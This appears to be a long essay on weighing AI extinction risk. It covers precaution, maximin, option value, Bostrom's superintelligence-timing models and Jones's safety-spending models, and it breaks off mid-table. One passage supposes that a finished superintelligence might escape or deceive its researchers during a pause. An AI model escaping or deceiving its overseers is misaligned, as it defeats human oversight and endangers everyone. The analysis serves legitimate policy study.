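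Both economists mentioned AI in passing. Nordhaus included "robotic enslavement" among the exotic possibilities that justify watching for extreme events. Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among half a dozen threats that might be as bad as climate change, though he considered climate change the most critical. He worried less about asteroids because astronomers know roughly how often they hit Earth, and less about genetically modified crops because natural selection has already tried countless combinations of genes. Nobody has similar evidence about superintelligent AI, so by his own standard it should have worried him at least as much as climate change did.

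### How bad is a disaster?

In *A Small Chance of Disaster*, Broome (2013) agreed with Weitzman that an unlikely disaster may be the most important consideration in a decision. He thought climate scientists focused too much on what was likely to happen.

But whether the unlikely disaster outweighs everything else depends on how bad it would be, which is a moral question. Broome, a philosopher, rejected the idea that the badness could be unlimited, since we are a finite species on a finite planet. He cited World Health Organization reports that the climate change we should expect anyway will kill tens of millions of people. A 1 in 100 chance of billions of deaths also comes to tens of millions of expected deaths. So the deaths in a catastrophe, weighted by probability, don't obviously matter more than the deaths likely to happen without one.

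Extinction would also prevent tens of trillions of people from existing. If that is bad, it could easily outweigh everything else. Yet most of us think that adding people to the world is neither good nor bad in itself, a view Broome called the intuition of neutrality. This suggests that failing to add them isn't bad either. Broome thought that anyone who shares the intuition but is horrified by extinction needs to explain why they are horrified.

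Even someone who shares that view has to count the people now alive. A 1% probability of an AI catastrophe means 80 million expected deaths among them, which we can compare with the deaths that a precaution would cause or fail to prevent.

### Weak and strong precaution

Many environmental agreements include a precautionary principle. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This is a weak version of the principle, and it leaves open how much to do. A strong version forbids any activity that might cause serious harm until its supporters show that it is safe.

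The weak version is easy to defend. In the workshop draft *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*, Rendall (2017) describes two advisers who disagree about whether you need extra fire insurance. The insurance costs $200 a year and is worth $500,000 to you if your house burns down. One adviser puts the chance of a fire at 1 in 10,000 a year, which makes the insurance worth $50 a year. The other puts it at 1 in 1,000, which makes it worth $500. Even if you think the first adviser has a 60% chance of being right and the second 40%, the insurance is worth $230 on average, so it is worth buying. Chappell averages over models of risk in the same way.

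The legal scholar Cass Sunstein explains a serious problem with the strong version in *Laws of Fear*. Most decisions carry risks on every side, so a principle that forbids taking serious risks forbids every option, including doing nothing. A regulator who keeps a drug off the market until it is proven safe protects people from its side effects, but other people may die because they can't get it. Precautions against climate change can also create risks. *Moral Uncertainty and Climate Change* points out that more nuclear power might help nuclear weapons spread, and that cooling the planet artificially could be catastrophic.

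Advanced AI might kill everyone, so the strong precautionary principle forbids building it. But AI might also cure diseases that will otherwise kill millions of people, so the principle seems to forbid stopping its development. A halt could also move the work to less careful developers.

Rendall answers that strong precaution should apply only to a few apocalyptic risks, where we have good theoretical or empirical reasons to think that one option is more dangerous than the other. Almost anything we do could conceivably end in disaster, but usually we have no more reason to fear acting than not acting. With greenhouse gases, however, we understand why higher concentrations are more dangerous than lower ones.

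This avoids the paralysis. Applied to AI, though, it also means that the people who would die of treatable diseases during a halt no longer count as a reason against it, because their deaths, which could number in the millions, would not amount to an apocalypse. It is also less clear that AI qualifies, since nobody has a comparable theory of it.

### When to choose the best worst case

Maximin is the rule that we should choose the option with the best worst case. Harry, the doctor who left his patient's tremor alone because he couldn't estimate any probabilities, was following it. It would be absurd as a rule for everyday life, because we would usually have to stay at home rather than risk being killed crossing the road.

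The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore defends a precautionary principle that uses maximin only under certain conditions, most of which he takes from John Rawls. The conditions are that we have no reliable probabilities, that we care little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees, and that the options it rejects have outcomes we can't accept. Gardiner adds that the outcomes must be realistic, so that we don't have to plan around every imaginable disaster.

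Climate change fits these conditions fairly well, as Gardiner argued. If cutting emissions means that rich countries grow slightly more slowly, they lose something that matters little beside a ruined planet. It is harder to apply them to AI:

| Condition | Does it hold for AI? |
| --- | --- |
| No reliable probabilities | Mostly. Estimates differ enormously, though few experts give zero |
| Little interest in gains above the guaranteed minimum | Not for people who could live much longer or escape poverty |
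| Unacceptable outcomes under the rejected options | Yes for rapid development, but some people may also find a long halt unacceptable |
| Realistic outcomes | Probably, since extinction through AI breaks no known law of nature |

The second condition causes the most trouble, because delay also harms people. A healthy, well-off thirty-year-old may care little about gaining more. Someone with an incurable cancer, whose guaranteed minimum is dying soon, may care about almost nothing except a treatment. A government that used maximin would treat everyone as if they were in the healthy thirty-year-old's position.

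The condition might still hold if the halt were short, or if researchers could develop medical AI without building anything more dangerous. Giving up one risky kind of AI for a few years sacrifices much less than giving up all AI forever. So Gardiner's conditions support a narrow precaution more strongly than a general ban.

### Three rules and one table

Suppose a government can let AI development proceed, stop it, or hedge by slowing it down and requiring strict testing. It doesn't know whether advanced AI would be safe or deadly. The numbers below are invented, and the value of stopping is set at zero.

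| Option | If AI would be safe | If AI would be deadly | Worst case | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proceed | 100 | −1,000 | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Hedge | 60 | −50 | −50 | 50 |

Maximin ranks options only by their worst cases, so it selects stopping, whose worst case is zero. The choice would be the same even if safe AI were worth a trillion.

Regret is the difference between what an option gives you and the best you could have had. If AI would be safe, stopping has a regret of 100 and hedging has a regret of 40. If AI would be deadly, hedging is 50 worse than stopping. Under the minimax regret rule, we choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, which here is hedging.

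Calculating expected value requires the probability that AI would be deadly. At 1%, proceeding is worth 89 and hedging about 59, but at 10% proceeding is worth −10 and hedging 49. Proceeding is best below about 4%, hedging is best from there to about 55%, and stopping is best above that. The middle half of AI researchers' estimates runs from 1% to 25%, so on these numbers some researchers should favour proceeding, others hedging, and hardly any stopping.

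Minimax regret doesn't need a probability, but adding an option that nobody following the rule would choose can change which of the other options it recommends, which seems wrong. Suppose the government could also spend heavily on defences that would gain 80 if AI is deadly and lose 500 if it is safe. Nobody following the rule would choose this option, because its largest regret is 600. But adding it raises the largest regret of hedging to 130 and leaves that of stopping at 100, so the rule now recommends stopping.

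Hedging looks good in the table mostly because it keeps more than half of the benefits and prevents nearly all of the harm. If it lost 200 instead of 50 when AI is deadly, stopping would be the minimax-regret choice. If slower development merely postponed the same disaster, hedging would have a payoff of 60 when AI is safe, which is worse than proceeding, and −1,000 when AI is deadly, which is no better.

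### What waiting is worth

If there is a 10% chance that AI is deadly and nobody can undo the decision to proceed, proceeding yields +100 with probability 0.9 and −1,000 with probability 0.1. Its expected value is −10, so going ahead now is worse than never going ahead.

Suppose the government can wait before deciding, which lowers its payoff by 5. If waiting reveals whether AI is safe, the government will go ahead only if it is, so waiting has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 − 5, or 85. If waiting reveals nothing, the government will still turn the project down and will have lost 5.

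"Option value" is economists' term for the value of being able to decide later. In this example it depends on the chance, *q*, that the government will learn something. Waiting is worth 90*q* − 5, which is positive when *q* is above about 5.6%. This low threshold explains why waiting often makes sense before an irreversible decision.

Most tests are imperfect, however. Suppose waiting allows a safety test that wrongly fails one safe system in ten. If the test catches 80% of deadly systems, waiting is worth 56. If it catches only 20%, waiting is worth −4, and the government would do better to drop the project immediately.

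A delay can also reduce the risk or create new options. If researchers use the time to halve the chance of disaster, proceeding afterwards is worth 95 − 50 − 5, or 40, even though nobody has learned whether this particular system is safe. If they instead develop a reliable way to shut the system down, so that the worst loss is 200, proceeding is worth 90 − 20 − 5, or 65. A delay that provides no information, safety or new options only loses 5 and isn't a hedge.

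Hedging turns into inaction when a government waits a year, learns nothing and renews the wait. It has gained nothing from its caution, and it can keep renewing until the losses from waiting exceed the project's entire value. Another year of waiting is worthwhile if it has a 10% chance of revealing the truth, for an expected gain of 9, but not if the chance falls to 5% and the expected gain to 4.5. A sensible pause should therefore begin with a list of what people expect to learn or build during it, and a date for checking whether they have.

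With AI, experts may never agree on a probability. Waiting for better tests or more reliable controls is more promising than waiting for agreement, but it works only if somebody is developing them and the research doesn't require more advanced systems.

People with lower estimates of the danger should also require a higher chance of learning the truth before they support a delay. If the chance of disaster is 5%, proceeding now is worth 45. Waiting is worth 90 if it brings full information and 40 if it reveals nothing, so it is better than proceeding only if it has more than a 10% chance of revealing the truth. Two governments could therefore agree about what a pause might achieve but disagree about whether to pause, because they estimate the danger differently.

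Weitzman thought both acting and waiting on climate change could cause irreversible losses. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a very long time, but money spent on unnecessary clean technology can't be recovered either. Climate disasters develop slowly enough to leave time for learning, but the climate takes centuries to respond fully, so we may learn too late to change course. With AI, releasing a dangerous system may be irreversible, but so are the deaths, during a delay, of people who would have benefited from a safe one. The flat cost of 5 does not show these deaths separately, but Nick Bostrom's model of the best time to launch superintelligence counts them explicitly.

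### Pettigrew on risk aversion and extinction

Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, argues that on some assumptions a cautious person should prefer hastening extinction to preventing it. He leaves open whether we should accept this result or treat it as a reason to reject the assumptions, which include the view that the value of the future is total human pleasure minus total human pain.

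Pettigrew compares doing nothing with giving to one of two imaginary charities. The first makes extinction slightly less likely, and the second makes it slightly more likely. If humanity survives, there is a 1 in 100,000 chance of a billion years of wonderful lives and a 1 in 10 million chance of a billion years of terrible ones. The wonderful future is assumed to be as good as the terrible one is bad, but it is 100 times as likely, so giving to the first charity has a much higher expected value than either alternative.

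But many people don't simply maximise expected value. In Pettigrew's example, a birdwatcher can see 49 new species for certain or take a 50% chance of seeing 100. The gamble is worth 50 on average, but taking the 49 seems reasonable. The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility allows this choice by giving extra weight to an option's worse outcomes. It replaces the probability *p* of doing at least as well as a given outcome with a smaller number, such as *p*^1.5. The birdwatcher's gamble is then worth about 35, less than the certain 49.

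This change greatly alters the weight given to very small probabilities. The weight on the wonderful future becomes 0.00001^1.5, or about 3 in 100 million. The weight on the terrible future becomes 1 − 0.9999999^1.5, or about 15 in 100 million. The terrible future now counts for nearly five times as much as the wonderful one, despite being 100 times less likely, so the charity that makes extinction more likely ranks highest.

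Pettigrew also argues that people who aren't averse to risk should act as if they were. He imagines eight hikers roped together on a dangerous mountain. Five would rather go on and three would rather turn back, but the leader has to decide without asking them. He thinks she should turn back, because when our choices could seriously harm other people, we should give extra weight to the most cautious among them.

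Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, think a better explanation is that the leader should turn back because it is wrong to expose people to a significant risk of harm without their consent. This also explains why a surgeon may perform a risky operation on a consenting patient without knowing how cautious the patient is in general. The principle is also more useful for AI, because it counts against developers who impose a risk of death on everyone and, just as strongly, against anyone who would deliberately make extinction more likely.

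They add that we can't easily defer to future people's attitudes to risk, because our choices affect who those people will be. Suppose a child born now would have an uncertain life and grow up cautious, while a different child born later would have a steady life and grow up adventurous. The cautious child's attitude would favour the steady life and the adventurous child's the uncertain one, so whichever child you have, deferring to their attitude implies that you should have had the other.

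Their most practical reply is that even a very cautious person has better ways to avoid a terrible future than causing extinction. Such a person could make the future better by working against permanent dictatorship, war or factory farming. Trying to cause extinction would probably require violence, and could easily leave the survivors in the kind of world it was supposed to prevent.

Pettigrew's conclusion also depends on counting a billion years of future lives. If only people alive today count, the risk of a billion years of misery drops out of the decision. An early death is close to the worst thing AI could do to most of these people, so risk aversion becomes an extra reason to prevent extinction.

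Kowalczyk and Venkatesh found that this kind of risk aversion can even count against keeping options open. In their example, civilisation on two planets has a 30% chance of becoming a dystopia and a 70% chance of becoming a utopia. A cautious decision-maker who squares the probabilities thinks the gamble isn't worth taking on either planet. Acting at once prevents it only on the first planet, while waiting has no downside and a 50% chance of providing a way to prevent it on both. Yet under the theory waiting is worth −15.5 and acting at once −2, because waiting adds a middling outcome that takes more weight from the best outcome than from the worst. Acting at once also has the higher expected value, but only because the gamble itself has positive expected value. It is strange for someone who thinks the gamble is bad to refuse a chance to prevent it that has no downside.

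## Launching superintelligence: now, later or never

About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from disease and ageing. If superintelligent AI could prevent those deaths, more people would die each day it was delayed, but launching it too early might kill everyone. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) sets out several models for weighing these dangers against each other.

Bostrom thinks building superintelligence is more like risky surgery than the Russian roulette some writers have compared it to. A patient with severe heart disease may die during the operation, but without it they have only months to live, and if it succeeds they gain many healthy years. We are all in a similar position, since hardly anyone alive today will be alive in a hundred years unless medicine changes radically. Bostrom's models are person-affecting, so they leave out future generations.

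### When launching raises life expectancy

In the simplest model, the only options are to launch now or never. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, Bostrom supposes, everyone could keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone immediately, launching raises life expectancy when

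(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, when *x* is below about 97%. If a successful launch would give people only 60 more years instead of 1,400, the limit is 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

More generally, let *m*₀ be the yearly chance of dying without superintelligence and *m*₁ the yearly chance with it, and let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be the quality of a year of life in each case. At a constant death rate *m*, life expectancy is 1/*m*, so launching is better when

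*x* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁) / (*q*₁*m*₀).

If life after a successful launch would also be twice as good, the limit of 33% rises to 67%.

The figure of 97% depends on everyone being rejuvenated if the launch doesn't kill them. If a launch we survive has only a 10% chance of giving people 1,400 years, and otherwise leaves their lifespans unchanged, the highest acceptable risk of death falls to 77%. If the chance is 1%, it falls to 25%. So someone who thinks superintelligence would probably be safe but is unlikely to cure ageing should accept much less risk than someone who expects a cure.

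A reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that earlier generations could have used the same reasoning to gamble everything on a slim hope of immortality. For example, a medieval king might have had an elixir with a 5% chance of giving everyone 1,400 more years of life and a 95% chance of killing them all. That is 70 more years per person in expectation. By that reasoning, he should make everyone drink it if they would otherwise have 40 years or fewer left. We would then probably never have been born, but on a person-affecting view that doesn't count against the elixir.

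### How long to wait

We could also launch later, when it is safer. Suppose the risk is *p*₀ today and safety research removes a constant share of what remains each year, so that after *t* years the risk is *p*₀e^(−*rt*). (Removing 10% a year makes *r* about 0.105.) Waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die before it happens. Bostrom's formula for the best launch time is

*t** = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

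or immediately, if the result is negative. This amounts to launching as soon as the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*). Until then, a little more research reduces people's chance of dying in the launch by more than the delay increases their chance of dying beforehand.

The longest waits occur when research reduces risk slowly but not negligibly. If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, we should launch once the risk falls to about 19%. That means waiting eight months if the risk starts at 20% and nine years if it starts at 50%. If research removes half the remaining risk each year, we should wait until the risk falls to about 3%, but that takes less than four years from a starting risk of 50%.

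However, the death rate in this model is too high for short delays. Bostrom represents 40 years of remaining life as a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, which would mean 200 million deaths a year. The actual figure is about 62 million (170,000 a day), or 0.78% of humanity, because most people alive today won't die for decades. If we use 0.78% instead, the launch point falls from 19% to about 6%, and the best wait starting from a 20% risk rises from eight months to about eleven years. The wait would be slightly shorter in practice, because the death rate would rise as today's population aged. The limit of 97% doesn't change, because it depends only on total life expectancy.

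### Discounting and diminishing value

The results also change if later years of life count for less. With a discount rate of 3% a year, 40 expected years are worth about 18, and 1,400 are worth only about 33. So the highest acceptable risk in a choice between launching now and never launching drops from 97% to 44%.

Discounting usually favours a later launch because it shrinks the distant benefits more than the danger of dying soon. But if life after the launch would be much better, an impatient person also wants that life to begin sooner, so discounting can favour an earlier launch. The delays below, from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assume that research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year.

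| Risk today | All years count equally | 3% discount rate | 3% discount rate, life twice as good afterwards | The same, with diminishing value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years | No delay | 1.1 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years | 11.1 years | 12.5 years |

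The last column allows for the possibility that ten extra years are worth more to someone who would otherwise live for 30 years than to someone who would otherwise live for 1,390. Bostrom points out that few people would toss a coin to decide whether to double their remaining life or die immediately. The column's figures come from raising the total number of years, adjusted for quality and discounted, to the power 0.74. Someone with these preferences would refuse the coin toss but, leaving discounting aside, would accept a 40% chance of immediate death in exchange for doubling their remaining life. Surely most people wouldn't, so the exponent, which Bostrom takes from research in health economics, probably overstates the average person's willingness to gamble.

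### Moving fast and then pausing

In a more detailed model, safety research speeds up once the finished system exists and researchers can study it directly. In one scenario, they reduce the risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first three or four months, 25% a year for the next twelve, and 5% a year after that. The risk falls by almost half in the first 16 months. The best pause lasts 16 months if the risk was 20% or 50% when the system was ready, and a little over six years if it was 80%.

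Bostrom sums up the lesson as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should build the system quickly, then pause before releasing it. But the rates of progress are assumptions, and the advice works only if people can study a finished superintelligence without its escaping or deceiving them. If the system is dangerous as soon as it exists, pausing after it is built is too late.

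Bostrom also considers tests that riskier systems are more likely to fail. Depending on the scenario, testing can lengthen or shorten the average wait before launch. In one case, it shortens the wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raises the average risk at launch from 15% to 17%, because the decision-maker launches sooner when the results are good. Testing increases expected value whether the wait gets longer or shorter, provided that people are willing to act on the results.

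Bostrom doesn't think this settles what anyone should do. Nobody can just choose a launch date, and a badly designed pause might push development into secret military projects or become a permanent ban. A leading company that uses part of its head start for extra safety work avoids many of these problems, but its pause ends when a rival catches up. Bostrom planned to work out the best timing if future generations count, but left this for a later paper that "might never get done".

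### The taxi driver and the Faust parameter

Häggström offers a much less favourable comparison. You are in a taxi with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead begins to lift for a ship. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. If each of you has 40 years left, the jump reduces your life expectancies by 146 days each.

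The surgery and taxi analogies lead to different answers because they differ in what we gain by taking the risk and in what happens if we don't. Häggström wrote about the taxi shortly before OpenAI released GPT-5. The taxi is the better comparison for a release like that, because GPT-5 was a useful product but could not cure ageing. A superintelligence that could cure every disease would be more like a taxi with a dying passenger and a hospital across the bridge. The jump might be a good gamble for the dying passenger, but still a bad one for the two healthy people beside them.

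In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson defines his "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe he would accept in exchange for learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He says it might be as high as 2%, which some readers mistook for a forecast. Separately, he estimates about a 2% chance that the race to build generative AI will play a central part in human extinction. He thinks it is at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, and favours continuing with extreme caution.

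Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new AI model separately. If every launch has an independent 2% chance of causing extinction, the chance of surviving *n* launches is 0.98ⁿ, which falls to 49% after 35 launches. Keeping the total risk of 35 launches to 2% would mean limiting the risk of each to about 0.06%, or 1 in 1,700.

The risks may not be independent, however. Suppose there is a 2% chance that all such systems are deadly, and otherwise they are all safe. The total risk is then 2%, however many we launch, and surviving the first launch is strong evidence that the rest are safe. But a more capable model may be dangerous in ways its predecessors weren't, so earlier successes offer limited reassurance. It would be better to set a limit on the total risk and require each developer to show how much of that limit its launch would use up.

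### Whose preferences, and whose consent?

Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom's models are about how long and how well people live, and largely leave out what they want. He expects that most people would be appalled by an offer of 1,000 years of life in return for even a 1% chance of dying in an AI apocalypse. Many people alive today also care whether humanity survives them, and a model that excludes future generations excludes this preference too.

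Bostrom does consider people's concern for their families. Grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, but young people may want an earlier one for their grandparents' sake, and he thinks the two roughly balance. This seems fair for concern within families, but no one needs an early launch for the sake of future generations, so nothing similar balances the wish for humanity to continue.

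Häggström also complains that Bostrom does not discuss consent in his paper. When a reader made a similar point, Bostrom replied that even a patient who makes the final decision may want someone to set out the trade-offs first. That is a reasonable defence of doing the calculations, but it weakens the comparison with surgery, which the patient has agreed to.

It isn't obvious how everyone on earth could agree to a launch. If each person had a veto, a single objector could stop it, and the same rule would stop almost every large engineering project. Yet Häggström cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's view that anything less than a veto isn't informed consent, because it leaves people no way to opt out. Häggström therefore asks for collective consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In his later critique of Bostrom, he asks that a solid majority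 of the world's population agree.

For collective consent, voters would need to know which system they were approving, how dangerous independent experts thought it was, and what would happen if they refused. They would also have to vote again on later, more powerful systems. One country's voters can't consent to risking the lives of everyone else, and billions of people live in countries without free elections. No existing institution could hold a global vote of this kind, though governments could move closer to collective consent by agreeing on safety standards that bind every company.

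Even a fair vote would expose a minority to a risk they had rejected, and people's interests differ widely. If research removes 10% of the risk each year, Bostrom's formula implies that someone with two years to live should favour an immediate launch at any risk below about 82%, while someone with 60 years left should wait until the risk falls to about 13%. A young majority could therefore make the dying wait, or a coalition of the old and sick could put young people's lives at risk.

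Bostrom thinks many social planners would give extra weight to the sick and the poor, because they are worse off, and that this favours an earlier launch. But unlike a dying patient who tries an experimental drug, people who launch superintelligence impose its risks on everyone else. Most people think it is worse to kill someone than to fail to save them. If they are right, those who want to launch need consent more than those who want to wait.

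### Jones's A.I. dilemma

Bostrom's limit of 97% comes from longer lives. The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, starts with money. In his first model, AI makes people's consumption grow by 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a 1% chance of extinction. Society should keep using it as long as

*δ* × *v* < *g*,

where *δ* is the yearly risk, *g* is the growth rate and *v* is the value of a year of life, expressed as a multiple of a year's consumption. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000, so *v* is about 6. At first, another year of AI costs 1% × 6, or 6% of a year's consumption, and gains 10%, so it is worthwhile. As people get richer, *v* rises, because they have more to lose and less need for extra money. They should stop when it reaches 10.

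The stopping point depends on how fast the value of extra consumption falls, which economists represent as *γ*. If *γ* is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. Society should then use AI for 40 years and become 55 times richer, at a one-in-three total risk of extinction. If *γ* is 2, each doubling adds only half as much as the last. Society should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk has reached 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, society shouldn't start at all, because the first year's risk is as bad as losing 12% of consumption and the gain is only 10%.

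In a second model, the whole risk comes at once, when society adopts AI. Jones calculates the highest risk worth taking:

| How fast the value of extra consumption falls | 10% growth, same lifespans | Infinite consumption, same lifespans | 10% growth, lifespans doubled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slowly (*γ* = 1.01) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| Faster (*γ* = 2) | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| Faster still (*γ* = 3) | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

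Infinite wealth makes little difference in the lower two rows because wellbeing has a ceiling when *γ* is above 1. If *γ* is 2, infinite wealth would raise the average American's wellbeing only from 6 to 7, and ordinary growth would close part of that gap anyway.

The ceiling does not apply to longer lives, because in this model a second century of life is as valuable as the first. If AI halves the death rate, life expectancy doubles from 100 years to 200, and people gain many more good years rather than slightly better ones. So if *γ* is 2 or more, the case for taking a large risk depends almost entirely on medicine. If ordinary research could double lifespans without superintelligence, the highest acceptable risk would fall back to about 6%, even if AI offered infinite wealth.

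Jones admits that in his models, a 10% chance of extinction is as bad as the certain death of 10% of the population. The same is true in Bostrom's go/no-go model. But nobody would let a company kill a third of humanity so that the rest could be 55 times richer. It may be fairer to expose everyone to the same risk than to choose victims, but extinction is worse in that it would leave nobody to rebuild.

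### A year's delay, with and without future generations

Whether to delay the launch depends heavily on whose lives count. Suppose a successful launch would prevent every death from then on. In a year's delay, 62 million people would die whom the launch could have saved. Counting only the 8 billion people now alive, the delay would have to cut the probability of catastrophe by more than 0.78 percentage points to save more lives than it loses.

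This figure treats every death as equally bad. If the people who die during the delay would each have gained only ten more years, and a catastrophe would take an average of 40 years from everyone, the delay has to cut the risk by only about 0.19 points. If a launch would prevent only a tenth of deaths, the original figure falls to 0.078 points.

We can then add future generations. Häggström cites an earlier and, he says, conservative estimate by Bostrom that 10¹⁶ people could live on earth in the future. If they count as much as we do, the year's delay has to cut the risk by only about 1 in 160 million. A delay that cuts it by 0.1 points is then clearly worthwhile, although it isn't if only existing people count:

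| Who counts | Expected lives saved by waiting a year | Lives lost by waiting | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 billion people alive today | 8 million | 62 million | Launch |
| 10¹⁶ future people as well | About 10 trillion | 62 million | Wait |

The result would be the same if the estimate of 10¹⁶ had only a 1% chance of being right. It also doesn't depend on a minuscule probability, as Pascal's mugging does, because 0.1 percentage points is 1 in 1,000. But it assumes that waiting is otherwise safe. If a year's delay also leaves us exposed to a 0.1% chance of extinction from war or engineered disease that superintelligence would have prevented, the delay gains nothing.

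Jones finds that caring more about the future can instead justify taking more risk. If *γ* is 2 and AI brings infinite wealth and doubles lifespans, the highest acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91% when he gives future years much more weight. All later generations would live longer too, so refusing AI would deprive them of an enormous number of years. But this holds only if refusing AI now means never having it. If society can wait a few decades and launch more safely, nearly all of those generations can still live longer.

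On whether future generations should count, *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* argues that, other things being equal, we are required to create people who would have good lives. If so, every person-affecting view is false. Many people will find this requirement harder to accept than the views it is supposed to refute, since it seems to imply that a couple who could easily raise a happy child do wrong by not having one.

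Even if the future counts, we don't automatically have a duty to wait. In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen notes that saying an option is best for the far future is different from saying we ought to choose it. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill try to get from the first claim to the second by arguing that the difference in value is vast, and that duty has to respond to stakes that large. Their argument is persuasive when waiting is merely expensive, but less so when it means withholding treatment from people who are dying now, because they may have a claim to our help that people who might never exist do not.

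### When moral theories disagree

A government that isn't sure whether future generations count could choose the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness. It would multiply the value of each option on each moral theory by its credence in that theory, then add up the results. Suppose it has 90% credence in the person-affecting view and 10% in the view that future people count equally. The year's delay loses a net 54 million lives on the first view and saves about 10 trillion on the second. The weighted total is about a trillion lives in favour of waiting.

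The second view would outweigh the first even with a credence of 1 in 100,000. This is fanaticism again, but with the tiny probability attached to a moral theory instead of an outcome. The calculation also assumes that a life has the same value on both theories, and it is hard to say what would make this true.

We could avoid both problems by giving each theory the same scale, for example by scoring its best option 1 and its worst option 0. Launching then scores 0.9 and waiting 0.1, so the government should launch. But as with minimax regret, adding an option that nobody wants can affect the choice between the others. Suppose the new option is a reckless launch that will certainly kill everyone. On the view that counts only existing people, launching then scores 1 and waiting slightly less, while on the other view the reverse is true. The choice between launching and waiting now depends on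 these small differences, which have nothing to do with the reckless launch.

In a moral parliament, we imagine that each theory sends delegates in proportion to our credence in it and that they bargain before voting, so no theory wins simply because it involves the largest numbers. In his reply to the reader who raised consent, Bostrom said that he wouldn't defend the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but that it might deserve a caucus in such a parliament. The view's delegates might agree to a longer wait before the launch if the other side agreed to spend heavily on medical research in the meantime.

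Nobody knows exactly what the delegates would agree to, because it depends on the rules of the debate, who proposes the options and what happens if they can't agree. Delegates who want to launch can refuse to compromise if deadlock means that companies carry on building superintelligence, and their opponents can do the same if deadlock means a halt. With simple majority voting, a theory with 51% of the delegates could ignore the rest, unless the rules protect minorities.

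Still, the imagined bargain is sensible. Better treatments for ageing that didn't require superintelligence would save people alive today and also reduce the harm of waiting. Bostrom gives an example in which we are confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years would then carry about the same risk of death as waiting less than ten years does now. Both groups of delegates could support this research, as long as the AI systems used for it weren't a dangerous step towards superintelligence.

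## Public spending on AI safety: a large duty without extreme assumptions

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones asked whether society should use dangerous AI at all. In a later paper, he assumes that someone will develop it anyway and works out how much a country should spend on making it safer. He argues for a large sum using the price that American regulators already put on deaths from pollution and road accidents, without assuming 10¹⁶ future people or relying on a tiny probability of an enormous prize.

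### The value of a statistical life

Economists estimate how much people would pay to avoid small risks of death. *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, by Shulman and Thornley, explains that they either ask a sample of people or look at what people spend on smoke alarms and how much extra they earn for dangerous work. Suppose the average person would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying this year. Ten thousand such people would together pay $10 million to save, on average, one of their lives. Economists call this $10 million the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

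In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) values a life at $10 million. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head (about $85,000). Spread over two decades, that is $5,000 a year, or between 5% and 6% of GDP. This is the most that anyone should pay to remove the whole risk. A programme that removed half of it would be worth half as much.

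Jones compares this with Covid-19, when the United States lost nearly 4% of GDP as people stayed home to avoid a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3%. Many experts think AI is at least as dangerous, so a similar sacrifice might be reasonable. He admits there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount. In an earlier paper, he and two colleagues estimated that society would have paid 28% of GDP to avoid a pandemic with a mortality rate of 0.44%.

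The comparison has a weakness that matters more than the exact percentages. In her discussion of the paper, *Existential AI risk* (2025), the economist Judith Chevalier points out that people who stayed at home during the pandemic mainly protected themselves, whereas nobody can buy private protection from extinction. People also knew that staying at home would reduce infections, but nobody knows how much safety a billion dollars of AI research would buy.

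### Jones's model

In the model, an average person divides an income between consumption, *c*, and safety spending, *x*, so as to maximise

*u*(*c*) + (1 − *δ*(*x*)) × *β* × *V*.

Here *u*(*c*) is the wellbeing from consumption now, *δ*(*x*) is the probability of extinction, *V* is the value of the rest of the person's life if humanity survives, and *β* discounts that value because it comes later. The person is entirely selfish and gives no weight to future generations. Extinction can happen only at the end of a single dangerous period of about ten years.

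Spending reduces the risk according to

*δ*(*x*) = *δ*₀ × [(1 − *φ*) + *φ* × e^(−*αx*)],

where *δ*₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, *φ* is the fraction of it that money can remove, and *α* is how well the money works. Jones's baseline has an initial risk of 1%, half of it removable. Spending an entire year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%. These are guesses, and Jones varies them:

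| Assumption | Best spending, as a share of GDP each year | Risk that remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
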